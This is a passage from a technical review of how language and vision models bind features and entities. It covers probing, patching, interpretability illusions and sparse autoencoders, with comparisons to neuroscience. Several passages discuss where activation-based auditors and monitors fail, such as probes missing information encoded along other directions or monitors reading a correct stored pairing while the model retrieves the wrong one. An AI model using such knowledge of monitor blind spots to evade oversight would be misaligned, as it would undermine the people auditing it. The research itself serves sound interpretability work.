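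The other three models fit this account less well. In Gemma-3-12B the effects were small. In the Llama models, changing the keys had a large effect on attention, changing the query had little, and the two changes did not cancel out when combined. The general strategy appears in both families, but only one of the four models shows clear evidence that heads match a tag in the query to a tag in the key. The tests also mostly used three boxes and one swap, although the tracing results held with more boxes and an extra, irrelevant swap.

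An auditor who reads the tags at the original sentences would still find Box R paired with the rabbit, although the model correctly answers "the sock". Similarly, if someone in a conversation first blames Alice for a lie and then corrects this to Bob, the pairing of Alice with the lie may remain readable in the activations after the model has stopped relying on it.

### Location as a tag in images

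The vision language model Qwen2-VL-7B seems to identify objects in a picture by their locations, since they have no order of mention. Assouel and colleagues showed it a grid of coloured shapes with a caption that described all but one of them, and the model had to describe the remaining one. In layers 19 and 20, its vector at the end of the caption mainly reflected where the missing object was. The vector reflected the object's colour and shape only in layers 23 to 27. The model apparently works out the location first and then uses it to retrieve the features.

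To test this, the researchers exchanged location tags much as Feng and Steinhardt had exchanged tags in text. They showed the model four objects and asked for the colour of one shape. They estimated the average difference between the keys of the image patches at two locations, then added it to one object's keys and subtracted it from the other's. The model then gave the other object's colour, with success scores of 93% to 99%. The exchange worked this well only in layers 21 to 28, which contain the heads that fetch features.

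The location signal was weaker when objects shared colours and shapes, and these models also make more binding errors in such cases. Assouel and colleagues tried to repair the signal by replacing the vector at the end of the caption, at layer 18, with an average vector from other images. In those images, the missing object was in the same place, but the objects had more distinct features.

| Grid | Distinct features | Shared features | Shared features, repaired |
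|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 4 × 4 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

The repair closed about half of the gap. It left the image vectors unchanged, so on the trials it corrected, the model must already have had the right features available but failed to retrieve them from the right location. But the new vector also encodes where the missing object is, so it would help equally if the model had failed to track which objects the caption had already covered, a slightly different error from giving an object the wrong colour. These results come from a single model, and the researchers don't know why shared features weaken the location signal.

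Location is also a poor tag for two objects in the same place. This would fit the errors Kelly and colleagues found with overlapping objects, although they didn't look inside the models.

### Object files

Psychologists proposed pointers of this kind long before researchers found tags in language models. In 1992, Daniel Kahneman, Anne Treisman and Brian Gibbs suggested that the visual system creates a temporary "object file" for each object and updates it as the object moves or changes. Zenon Pylyshyn proposed a related idea, visual indexes, which pick out a few objects without describing them. Assouel and colleagues mention Pylyshyn's theory as a parallel to their location tags.

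So far, this likeness is mostly verbal. An object file is supposed to stay with its object. If a bird flies behind a tree and comes out on the other side, the same file should still apply in the new location. The tags in Qwen2-VL belong to places in a still image, and those in Llama2 mainly follow the order of words. Oh and Demberg's models don't seem to update a file either, since they keep the original pairing and redirect the search.

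A video in which two identical shapes trade places would allow a more direct comparison. If a model's tag follows its shape, the tag behaves like an object file. If the tag stays where the shape used to be, it only records location.

### Places in a sequence

Both sides of the comparison with the prefrontal cortex have been measured. *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* describes an experiment in which monkeys saw three targets light up one after another, out of six arranged in a hexagon, and after a delay had to look at them in the same order. During the delay, neural activity split into three nearly orthogonal subspaces, one for each place in the sequence. Each subspace was a plane in the space of firing rates, and the six possible targets formed a hexagon in it. According to *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*, single neurons in this area respond to combinations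 of a location and a place in the sequence, and all the subspaces are active at the same time.

Both the monkeys' neurons and the language models index items by their order, but the geometry differs. A language model can simply add a tag to an item because every item has its own token position. The prefrontal neurons have to hold all three targets at once. If they added contents and tags, then target A followed by target B would give

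(A + tag₁) + (B + tag₂) = A + B + tag₁ + tag₂,

and B followed by A would give the same total. This is the problem of the red square and the blue circle again. Separate subspaces avoid it in the same way as the matrix method described earlier, by placing the first and second targets in different planes. A language model would need something similar whenever it has to keep several pairs in the vector at one position.

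The geometry is more alike when one of the remembered items becomes relevant. *A recurrent neural network model of prefrontal brain activity* describes recordings from macaques that remembered two items along orthogonal axes. After a cue indicated which item mattered, its representation rotated into a common subspace, where the same readout could work for either item. Li and Webb found a comparable rotation in their small transformers on the pattern task. In this task, a network given "cat dog cat" must continue "sun moon" with "sun". The network stored the two candidate words in separate subspaces, then rotated them according to the pattern so that the output layer could read the right word.

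The measured geometries do resemble each other, but the mechanism may not be common in large models. Li and Webb note that pretrained language models apply such patterns through other kinds of attention heads. The orthogonal axes are also weak evidence on their own. The recurrent networks that reproduced the monkeys' data had such axes even before training, because the two items entered through separate inputs.

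### Swap errors in working memory

People also confuse items they are holding in mind. Someone who has just seen several coloured bars and has to name the colour of the one on the left sometimes names the colour of another bar. Psychologists call this a swap error. Bays (2016), in *Evaluating and excluding swap errors in analogue tests of working memory*, estimated that swaps make up more than a third of responses when people have to remember eight items. When a location indicates which item to report, people are most likely to swap it with the items nearest to it.

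The language models' errors have a similar pattern, in which an imprecise pointer tends to land on a neighbour. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied in a signal for a position in the middle of the list, many of the answers came from nearby positions, and Feng and Steinhardt's models confused tags that were close together. But people make swap errors spontaneously, whereas these errors followed an intervention. A fair comparison would need the mistakes models make on long lists without intervention, sorted by how far each wrong answer was from the right one.

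Researchers still disagree about what causes swap errors in people. *Alpha phase coding supports feature binding during working memory maintenance* reviews the main explanations. People might store the wrong pairing, guess one of the items they remember, or remember the cue feature imprecisely. In the last case, a person asked for the colour of the bar tilted at 40° may give the colour of a bar tilted at 50°, even though they remember both colours correctly.

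In *Swap errors in visual working memory are fully explained by cue-feature variability*, McMaster, Tomić and colleagues (2022) varied how precisely people could remember either the cue feature or the feature they had to report. Swaps became more common as memory for the cue feature got worse. The researchers could also predict how often swaps occurred from how accurately people recalled the cue feature when they had to report it directly. This counts against guessing as an explanation for swaps, and it leaves few swaps that wrongly stored pairings could explain.

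Alleman, Panichello and colleagues (2024), in *The neural basis of swap errors in working memory*, looked for the cause in neural recordings from two macaques. Each monkey saw two coloured squares, one above the other. After a delay, a cue indicated which square mattered, and after a second delay the monkey had to choose that square's colour on a colour wheel. The estimated swap error rate was 8% to 19% for monkey E and 4% to 8% for monkey W. In each session, the researchers recorded 80 to 181 units (single neurons or small clusters) across several brain areas. They used the correct trials to estimate the activity expected for each arrangement of colours.

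If the monkeys had stored the wrong pairing, activity before the cue should have resembled the exchanged pattern on trials that ended in a swap. The evidence for this was weak: the estimated share of swap trials with that pattern was 0.30 to 0.58 for monkey E and 0.44 to 0.64 for monkey W, and only 5 of the 23 sessions clearly supported it. After the cue, activity on swap trials resembled one of the two error patterns much more often, with shares of 0.67 to 0.79 for monkey E and 0.74 to 0.88 for monkey W, and 21 of the 23 sessions supported this. Monkey E's brain mostly seemed to have registered the cue correctly but selected the wrong colour. For monkey W, a misread cue was about as likely, and some errors may have come from a wrong pairing.

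In a second version of the task, the cue came before the squares. On trials that ended in a swap, a decoder could read the cue from activity during the first delay. It was as accurate as on correct trials in monkey E and slightly less accurate in monkey W. Decoding got much worse once the colours appeared. The monkeys had apparently remembered the cue but misapplied it.

Alleman and colleagues conclude that many swap errors occur when the brain selects among correctly stored items. The repair in Qwen2-VL suggests a similar cause in the model, since improving the location signal at the end of the caption corrected answers without changing the stored image. However, the monkey data are correlational, while the repair was an intervention that supplied the right location.

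An auditor can look for both kinds of failure in a language model. Suppose the model wrongly answers that Bob told the lie. The auditor could read the pairing stored at the original statement, then check which statement the pointer heads attend to just before the answer. If the pairing is correct but the heads attend to the wrong statement, the model has selected the wrong item. A monitor that reads only the stored pairing would find it correct and miss the error.

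## Binding information that can be decoded but is not used

An auditor who looks for a pairing in a model's activations has to find out how much information about the pairing they contain and whether the model uses it. Huang and colleagues proposed a way to measure the amount in bits, where one bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers.

### Measuring binding in bits

Huang and colleagues describe each scene with two lists. F records which features are present, such as red, blue, square and circle, and O records which objects are present, such as a red square and a blue circle. Z is the model's representation of the scene. The mutual information I(O;Z) is the number of bits by which knowing Z reduces the uncertainty about O. Huang and colleagues call this whole reduction binding information, but part of it may come from learning which features are present. They therefore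 also define a conditional version, which counts only what remains once the features are known and is what "binding information" means from here on:

I(O;Z|F) = I(O;Z) − I(F;Z).

The subtraction works because O determines F. If a scene contains a red square, it contains something red, so any information Z carries about the features is part of the information it carries about the objects.

Suppose a scene is equally likely to show a red square with a blue circle or a blue square with a red circle. The features are the same in both cases, so I(F;Z) is zero for any representation. A plain sum of feature vectors is also the same in both cases, so it carries 0 bits of binding information. A perfect code has a different vector for each scene and carries 1 bit. A code that indicates the right scene 90% of the time and the wrong one 10% of the time carries

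1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.53 bits.

The subtraction matters when the features vary. We can add two more scenes, a green square with a yellow circle and a yellow square with a green circle, and make all four equally likely. The plain sum then distinguishes the red and blue scenes from the green and yellow ones, so it carries 1 bit about the objects. That bit is entirely about features, so subtracting it leaves zero binding information.

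### Summary token and patches

Huang and colleagues applied the measure to vision transformers. These networks have a vector for each image patch and usually a summary token, a single vector that collects information about the whole image. The main test used DINOv2-Large and pictures of 18 non-overlapping coloured shapes. Each picture used six of eight possible colours and six of eight possible shapes. The test pictures used selections of colours and shapes that were not in the training pictures.

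In the test pictures, O had an uncertainty of 39.9 bits and F had 7.0, so a perfect representation would contain 32.9 bits of binding information. The researchers trained several kinds of probe to recover this information.

| Vectors and probe | Information about objects | Binding information beyond features |
|---|---|---|
| Summary token, linear | 5.7 bits (14%) | 0.3 bits (1%) |
| Summary token, quadratic | 17.9 bits (45%) | 12.5 bits (38%) |
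| Summary token, deep network | 19.4 bits (49%) | 13.9 bits (42%) |
| All patches, attention | 36.8 bits (92%) | 31.0 bits (94%) |

The summary token held less than half of the binding information, and the full set of patches held nearly all of it. The patches' high score isn't very surprising, since the objects were in separate places and the probe could look up the right patch. When an object was present, the probe's attention was almost always highest at its location. Overlap makes binding harder even for an encoder that does well on separate shapes. With three-dimensional objects, the share of binding information fell from 59% to 45% as a lower camera made the objects hide more of each other. That share was measured in a representation that joined the summary token to the average of the patches.

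Vision language models usually receive all the patches. If their encoders resemble DINOv2, many of their binding errors on uncluttered pictures probably arise after the encoder, when the language model has to retrieve the right features.

### What the choice of probe changes

Each probe assigns a probability to every object being present, and its loss, *L*, measures how surprised it is by the correct list, in bits. The loss can't be lower than the uncertainty that remains when Z is known, so

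I(O;Z) ≥ H(O) − L,

where H(O) is the original uncertainty about the objects. Apart from sampling error, a weak probe can make a representation seem to contain less information about objects than it does, but never more.

The estimate of binding information has no such guarantee, because it is one estimate minus another. If the feature probe misses some information about features, the subtraction counts that information as binding. Huang and colleagues used a quadratic feature probe for the summary token. Their deep-network feature probe was slightly better, and using it would lower the 13.9 bits by about 0.3. That difference is small, but a poor feature probe could make a representation that only lists features appear to bind them into objects.

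The linear probe found almost no binding information in the summary token, while the quadratic probe found 12.5 bits. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector, whereas a quadratic probe can also multiply them by each other. For a red square, one version of the quadratic probe calculates

(U_red *x*) · (V_square *x*),

where *x* is the summary token together with some information about the other objects. If U_red *x* recorded where the picture was red, for example, and V_square *x* recorded where there were squares, the product would measure how far the two overlapped. This version uses the same U for every red object and the same V for every square, yet its loss was only 2.4 bits higher than that of a quadratic probe with separate weights for each object. Most of the pairing information that the quadratic probe recovered therefore follows a general rule.

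Huang and colleagues prove that processing can't add binding information, so no layer can contain more of it than the image does. A powerful enough probe could recover every pairing from the raw pixels, where no binding has happened yet. A high probe score therefore doesn't show that the network has done the binding. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it also doesn't show that the network can use the information.

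### Current and previous characters

In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) examined both what a language model stores and what it uses. They gave Qwen3-32B 10,000 prompts, each describing eight characters. Four sentences about each character implied one of 15 traits, such as patience or bravery. They recorded the model's activations at the full stops, in layer 45 of 64.

An ordinary probe would look for a single direction that means "patient". Bogdan and Lindsey allowed for several. Their multi-slot probe has a set of linear classifiers, which they call slots, and a router for each character that decides how much weight to give each slot at each position. The probabilities for a character's trait are

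softmax(Σₖ αₖ Wₖᵀ*h*),

where *h* is the activation, Wₖ is the classifier for slot *k*, and αₖ is the weight the router gives it. The researchers trained the classifiers and routers together, without specifying what any slot should represent.

With one slot, the probe identified 29.7% of the traits across all characters and later positions, compared with 6.7% for random guessing. Accuracy rose to 47.0% with two slots and 56.3% with four. One slot had specialised in the character being described and another in the character just before. At the full stops in Bob's description, for example, the probe identified Bob's trait almost perfectly and did well on the trait of the character immediately before him. It did much worse on earlier characters, except the first.

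The weights of these two slots were nearly unrelated (r = 0.11), so the direction for "the current character is patient" is almost no help in predicting the direction for "the previous character is patient". The pattern of similarities between traits also differed between the slots (r = 0.34), so one slot is not just a rotated copy of the other.

The same two slots appeared when the user and the assistant took turns describing characters, and even when they described themselves. Neither speaker had a fixed slot. An auditor who trained a probe for "the user is dishonest" on the user's turns might therefore miss the same information in the assistant's reply, where it could be encoded along a different direction.

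### Which tasks use the previous character's slot?

Bogdan and Lindsey tested what the model does with these slots by changing its activations while it answered questions about shorter lists. The table shows the results of changing the information that one character's tokens carried about the previous character.

| Question | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| Who came after Alice? | Shifted towards another name |
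| Do any neighbours have opposite traits? | Shifted towards "yes" |
| Is anyone tall? | Almost none |
| What is the tall character called? | Almost none |

For example, the model might be asked who came after Alice in the list Zed, Alice, Bob, Carol, David, Elaine, where each character has a trait. The researchers also ran the model on the list with Alice and Carol swapped, so that David came after Alice. They then copied the activations at Bob's and David's sentences from this second run into the first. These sentences had the same words in both lists but followed different characters. The copying shifted the model's preference from "Bob" towards "David". Copying the keys, which determine where attention heads attend, had more effect than copying the values, which contain the information the heads move.

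The researchers needed another method for the question about opposite traits, because copying Bob's activations from a list where he clashed with Alice might also copy the model's conclusion that they clashed. Instead, they edited Bob's activations directly. If Bob was cool and Alice was tall, they added the direction for "the previous character is uncool" and subtracted the one for "the previous character is tall". Making this change in the input to the model's MLP layers, which process each token position separately, made the model more likely to answer "yes", and the reverse change made it less likely. Changing the keys and values did not have this effect, so the MLP layers seem to compare the two characters.

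For the question "Is anyone tall?", the researchers started from a list in which nobody was. When they copied in the activations at Alice's sentence from a list in which she was tall, the model answered that someone was tall. Copying the activations at Bob's sentence instead had almost no effect, although a probe could read Alice's trait there. This is good evidence that the model doesn't use Bob's tokens to answer this question, because one tall character anywhere should be enough for a "yes". The result for the tall character's name is less conclusive, because Alice's own tokens still contained the original pairing and the model might use the copy at Bob's tokens only if the original were missing.

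### Two pairings on one word

Bogdan and Lindsey then tried to force models to keep two pairings in one place. They gave the model text such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." The model then had to complete a sentence such as "Bob is the one who prepares". "Food" belongs with Alice in one relation and Bob in the other, so marking it with one person's binding tag would not be enough.

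Each of 100 variations came with four questions. A model that stored one pairing for each object and guessed the other would answer 75% correctly, so 75% is the relevant baseline. Qwen3-32B did little better than the 50% expected from guessing, and even large models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B regularly made mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among the newest models tested, succeeded most consistently.

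Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. They also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where the model can store each pairing at a different name. All versions had the same number of facts, so the difficulty probably comes from having two pairings at one word. Bogdan and Lindsey left out answers that named neither object, up to 21% of the total for some models, so the scores slightly understate how often the models failed.

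The researchers could not look inside the two successful models, but they suggest that these models may have a combined code for "Alice prepares", keep each person and verb in a separate slot, or store the second pairing at the next token, such as the full stop. The test also required an immediate answer, whereas a model that reasons in writing could avoid the difficulty by first splitting the sentence into simple ones.

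### Wrong answers with the right value inside

A model can also fail to use information that it needs. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, gave small models texts that assigned a word to each of two keys, such as KEY1 = [apple] and KEY2 = [banana], with hundreds of filler tokens after each. They then asked which word belonged to KEY1. A model could err by giving neither word or by giving the word for KEY2. The second kind made up 65% to 100% of errors, depending on the model and the amount of filler.

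On trials where Qwen2.5-3B chose the wrong candidate, a linear probe on its final layer recovered the correct word 74% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing. If each of 50 words is equally likely, identifying one takes 5.6 bits, and a probe with this accuracy must recover at least 3.4 of those bits.

Karim and colleagues express the gap as a ratio,

I(V;Y) / I(V;H),

where V is the correct word, H is the model's internal state and Y is the candidate it prefers. The ratio is 1 if the answer carries all the available information and close to 0 if it carries hardly any.

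The probe result shows that the correct word was still present, but not that the model had connected it with KEY1. In the researchers' template, the question is about KEY1, which always comes first, so the probe could succeed by finding the first word. A better test would make half the questions about KEY2 and train one probe on both kinds. The probe would then have to find "apple" or "banana" depending on the key.

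Restating the correct assignment near the question raised Qwen2.5-3B's score from 0 to 399 out of 400 when each stretch of filler was 1,024 tokens long. This doesn't show where the original failure occurred, because the model could have used the new statement without recovering anything from the old one.

### The decoder's dictum

Neuroscientists had a similar argument over brain scans. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, criticise what they call the "decoder's dictum", the inference that if researchers can decode information from neural activity, that is strong evidence that the activity represents it. They use "represents" to mean that the activity carries the information and the brain uses it.

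The usual defence of the dictum is that a linear classifier adds up its inputs much as a neuron does, so if the classifier can read the information, the next neuron could too. Ritchie and colleagues reply that even linear classifiers are "informationally greedy", since they exploit any difference between two conditions, whether or not the brain uses it.

Most cells in the visual area MT respond to the direction of motion, while fewer than half of those in V1 do. Yet one functional MRI study classified stimuli more accurately from V1 (86%) than from MT (65%). Later work found a bias in how strongly cells respond to different directions in V1 but not in MT, which seems to explain the contrast. The decoding scores therefore reveal little about how the two areas encode motion. Decoding from scans can also miss information that an area represents. In monkeys, researchers could not decode a face's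 identity from scans of certain areas, although recordings from single neurons showed that these areas strongly represent it.

Linking the decoded information to behaviour helps, but Ritchie and colleagues don't consider it enough. In one study, researchers could decode an object's category from two parts of the visual system, but in only one of them was the information clearer on trials that people got right. That part is therefore a better candidate for what people used. However, a signal the brain doesn't use can still predict behaviour if it is correlated with one the brain does use. Ritchie and colleagues recommend testing a psychological model of how people use the activity, for instance by checking whether people respond faster when the activity lies further from the boundary between two categories.

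Some of these problems disappear in artificial networks, where researchers can record every activation exactly instead of relying on blurred scans. But classifiers still pick up any predictive information in the data, including information the network doesn't use. A probe at Bob's tokens can therefore decode Alice's trait even if the model never retrieves it from there.

Neuroscientists also tend to reject nonlinear classifiers as too powerful, whereas Huang and colleagues used them deliberately. Both choices can be reasonable, because a powerful probe gives a better estimate of how much information is present, while a restricted one gives a hint of how easily the network could use it. But ease of use depends on the network. Attention heads multiply projections of activations when they compare queries with keys, so a transformer may be able to use some information that a linear probe misses.

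### What an intervention adds

An intervention changes a code and leaves the model's own later layers to process the result, so it can test directly whether those layers use the code. Shadlen and Movshon raised the same question about synchrony in the brain.

Matching brackets is a simple example of binding, since each closing bracket has to go with the right opening one. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) decoded the nesting depth, a measure of distance, and the bracket to close next from the networks it studied. Removing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, but blocking attention to the bracket that had to close next made it collapse.

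A network can also use information that probes recover poorly. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count objects. They took the vector for one object in a two-object picture and copied it to the same position in a one-object picture. In the middle layers this changed the network's count from one to two, although probes recovered the count poorly from these vectors. In the final layers probes recovered the count more than 90% of the time, but copying the vectors changed nothing. By then the network had apparently passed the count to the summary token, which it uses to make its prediction.

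An auditor who chose the layer with the best probe would have chosen the wrong place to intervene. But a patch that changes the answer doesn't show exactly what information it carried. Huang and Chang found that, in pictures with three or four objects, patches often moved the count towards the other picture's count without reaching it.

### A patch that creates its own effect

Copying a whole activation transfers all the information in it, so researchers often try to swap just one direction. They may find that direction by optimisation, searching for one that changes the answer as their hypothesis predicts. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how this search can find such a direction in a part of the network that doesn't normally carry the information.

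They illustrate the problem with a network that copies a number, *x*, through three hidden units:

*h* = (*x*, 0, *x*),  output = 0·*h*₁ + 2·*h*₂ + 1·*h*₃ = *x*.

The first unit varies with the input, but the output doesn't depend on it. The second would affect the output but is zero for every input. Only the third carries the signal. If we run the network on 1 and patch in the value from a run on 5, but only along the direction that weights the first two units equally, both units increase by 2 and *h* changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2×2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the input had been 5.

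The direction combines two units, the first of which varies between runs but has no effect on the output. The patch uses the difference in that unit to switch on the second, which does affect the output but never varies without the patch. An experimenter who saw only the output might conclude that these two units carry the number.

Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small. Their task uses a sentence in which Mary and John visit a shop and John then gives something to someone. The model has to supply the name "Mary", and it relies on which name came first. The researchers swapped this information between sentences with the names in opposite orders and measured how much the model's preference for the right name fell. A fall of more than 100% means the model came to prefer the wrong name on average. The researchers then removed the part of each direction that the relevant later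 weights ignore.

| What they swapped | Fall in preference | After removing the ignored part |
|---|---|---|
| One direction in an MLP layer | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% |
| The whole residual stream vector | 123.6% | |

The MLP direction had a large effect, but swapping the whole layer had no effect of the expected kind. Most of the direction's effect depended on a part that the layer's output weights cancel out. Such a part can exist because the layer has 3,072 hidden units but only 768 outputs. The researchers also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, so the effect doesn't require anything the layer has learned. The residual stream direction passed the same checks.

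### The dispute over the illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. Several of them had developed the search method. They regard the effect as a real property of representations spread over many units. For instance, the MLP layer could contain two name-order signals that normally cancel out, and a patch along one direction would separate them. Makelov and colleagues had considered this possibility but thought it unlikely, since almost every MLP layer between two communicating parts of a network would need such a pair.

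Wu and colleagues also argue that the test rejects good explanations. In the small network, the third unit carries the signal. But removing the part of its direction that doesn't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this vector gives 1.8 instead of 5.

That calculation depends on the length of the vector. Patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length one, and rescaling this one to that length makes the output 5 again. Removing the ignored part of the misleading direction leaves the same direction, so it also gives 5 with rescaling and 2.6 without it. The test therefore rejects both directions or neither. Wu and colleagues are right that the test can't identify the good direction in this network, but their example doesn't show that it rejects only the good one.

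The GPT-2 evidence is harder to dismiss. Wu and colleagues point out that the MLP patch changed the model's final choice in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They add that a 50% fall in preference can be trivial, as when the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. But GPT-2 started with average odds of about 33 to 1 in favour of the right name. A 46.7% fall in preference would take those odds to roughly 6 to 1, which is a substantial change even though the model would usually still choose the right name.

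Their criticism of a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, is stronger. Makelov and colleagues searched for a new direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so a direction that only produces one particular answer could pass. In the experiment with names, however, they tested the direction on new names and sentences.

Both groups recommend checking more than whether a patch changes the output. Makelov and colleagues advise searching in the residual stream, where information has fewer ways around the patch, and identifying which components write to a direction and which read from it. Wu and colleagues insist on many training examples and separate test examples.

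The main experiments on binding in language models are less exposed to this problem. Feng and Steinhardt estimated their tags from average differences and didn't search for a direction that changed the answer. Bogdan and Lindsey copied all the activations for a sentence in three of their four tasks. In the fourth, on opposite traits, they added a direction, which has a different weakness because it can damage the model. When they changed Alice's own representation, both the intended change and its reverse made "yes" more likely, which suggests damage. When they changed what Bob's tokens carried about Alice, the change and its reverse moved the answer in opposite directions, as they should if the signal is genuine.

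## What sparse autoencoders show and miss

Many experimenters take the direction they want to change in a model from the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) calls these entries latents and reserves "feature" for what the model itself represents, since the two may not match.

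Given the activation *x* at one token position, a common type of SAE computes

*f* = ReLU(W_e(*x* − *b*) + *c*),  *x̂* = W_d *f* + *b*.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each number in *f* is the activity of one latent, and the matching column of W_d is the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction, *x̂*. Training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *fᵢ*.

The squared error favors accurate reconstruction, and the penalty keeps most latents at zero for any given token. Every column of W_d has length one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the activities and lengthening the columns. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the most active latents.

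Researchers then label each latent by looking at the texts that activate it most. The result is a list of labels for each token, such as "red" and "square". The labels have no order, because the terms of a sum can be added in any order, and nothing links one label to another. The SAE also processes each token separately. *Priors in Time* (2026) shows that standard SAEs in effect treat the concepts at one token as independent of those at earlier tokens.

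Neuroscientists who recorded from single neurons also ended up with labels but no links between them. In Rosenblatt's example, an experimenter could correctly label all four neurons ("triangle", "square", "upper" and "lower") and still not know whether the square was in the upper half. Sparse dictionary learning also has roots in neuroscience. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) notes that researchers first used it to model neurons as the sparse factors behind natural images. Interpretability researchers instead treated a network's neurons as the data and looked for the factors behind them.

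### One concept, two latents

In 2024, Wattenberg and Viégas worked out what an SAE would find if a model did bind features. Suppose a layer represents an ordered pair, such as the animal on top and the animal underneath, as

*z* = *x* + A*y*,

where *x* and *y* are each a sum of a few of the *m* feature vectors *v*₁, …, *vₘ*, and A is a fixed matrix. Writing out the sums gives

*z* = Σ *aᵢvᵢ* + Σ *bᵢ*A*vᵢ*.

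If A is random, the vectors A*vᵢ* are nearly at right angles to the vectors *vᵢ*. The activation then looks like a sparse sum of 2*m* features, so a good SAE should return 2*m* latents, with each concept appearing once as *vᵢ* and once as A*vᵢ*. Wattenberg and Viégas call these copies "echo" vectors. An ordered list of three items would produce three copies of each concept.

The SAE preserves the pairing in this case. A duck on a capybara activates "duck" and "A·capybara", while a capybara on a duck activates "capybara" and "A·duck". But "duck" and "A·duck" both respond to texts about ducks, so a researcher may label both "duck", and the two scenes then get the same list of labels. Anyone who knew A could sort the latents into pairs and recover which animal was on top.

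SAEs trained on real models find latents that look like echoes. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) reports one latent for "Aunt" and another for "the last token was Aunt" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. Attention heads connected the first latent, at the word "Aunt", to the second, at the name that followed. *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Knittel, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-2's attention matrices are made up of nearly orthogonal vectors. Such matrices could do the job of A, though this doesn't show that GPT-2 uses them to bind anything.

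Wattenberg and Viégas suggested a stronger test: looking for a single matrix that maps many latents onto their echoes. The nearest thing to such a test is Bogdan and Lindsey's work with probes in Qwen3-32B, which found current-character and previous-character slots. Neither slot is a rotated copy of the other, so any matrix mapping one to the other would have to be something other than a rotation. With only 15 traits in a space of thousands of dimensions, some matrix will almost always fit. A convincing test would fit the matrix on some pairs and use it to predict others.

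### Predicting and steering

Because of echoes, the best direction for predicting a behaviour can differ from the best one for changing it. In the toxicity example near the start of this report, *v* marks the current token as toxic and A*v* marks the previous token as toxic. A probe that learned either A*v* or *v* + A*v* could predict the behaviour well.

The most effective edit has the form

*t* − c₁*v* − c₂A*v*,

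with weights that depend on what later layers do with each direction. If the next word's toxicity depends four times as strongly on *v* as on A*v*, then for an edit of a given size, c₁ should be four times c₂. An SAE might supply both directions, but it can't supply the weights. The researcher has to find those by experiment.

Wattenberg and Viégas acknowledge that echoes may not cause such gaps in real networks, since a probe can also pick up a correlate of the behaviour. The Qwen3-32B slots are a more specific case, because the direction for the previous character's trait affects some answers but not others. An auditor who finds two latents for "dishonest" should therefore test each on the behaviour in question before concluding whether dishonesty influences it.

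### Latents that never appear

Wattenberg and Viégas also describe the opposite problem, where the dictionary leaves out information that the model represents. They call this information "dark matter". If a model binds by multiplying vectors, *m* features can produce *m*² combinations, so 1,000 features could need a million latents. A dictionary might include "inspiring" and "architecture" but not be trained on enough examples to learn "inspiring architecture".

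Binding ID vectors could be even harder to recognise. They only have to differ within one text, so they might not form clusters that an SAE could learn. Even if an SAE did learn a latent for one of these vectors, the latent would respond to Alice in one text and to a sock in another, and a researcher might dismiss it as meaningless.

Later work makes this worry less serious for the models studied so far, because their tags largely follow the order in which items are mentioned. A latent for "second item in the list" would be easy to overlook but possible to label.

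### A model whose binding is known

*Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine learning conference ICML, tested SAEs on a small transformer whose binding mechanism the researchers had already worked out. *Investigating Relational Composition*, a write-up by a project member, gives the details. The model had two layers with two attention heads each and no MLP layers. Each prompt listed five to eight facts, such as "Alice lives-in Paris", then named a relation and an entity. The model had to supply the missing item, and it answered every test question correctly.

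The first layer puts two things at the comma after each fact. One head writes an "address", made from the entity and the relation, and the other writes the "payload", here Paris. A linear probe could read each of them with 100% accuracy. For 1,000 combinations of entity and relation, the researchers compared the average address with the sum

μ + **u**(entity) + **v**(relation),

where μ is the same for every address. The sum explained 99.8% of the variance between combinations. The model had therefore not learned a separate code for each combination.

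In the second layer, the heads at the question mark search for the comma with the matching address, and they ranked the right comma first in every test prompt. To test whether the addresses control the answer, the researchers copied the right address onto a wrong fact. The model's output was then split between the two facts. When they also corrupted the original address, the output switched firmly to the wrong fact's payload.

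They then trained SAEs with 1,024 latents, about eight of them active at a time. For each item, they picked the latent that detected it best and calculated its F1 score, which is 1 only if the latent is active exactly when the item is present.

| What the latent should detect | Activation | Average best F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Output of the address head | 0.585 |
| Relation | Output of the address head | 0.778 |
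| Payload | Residual stream after layer 1 | 0.958 |
| Entity and relation together | Residual stream after layer 1 | 0.195 |

The reconstructions still explained more than 99% of the variance, and *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* reports that the model kept its full accuracy when running on them. The SAEs had preserved the address without giving it clean latents of its own. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the list of latents is a good description.

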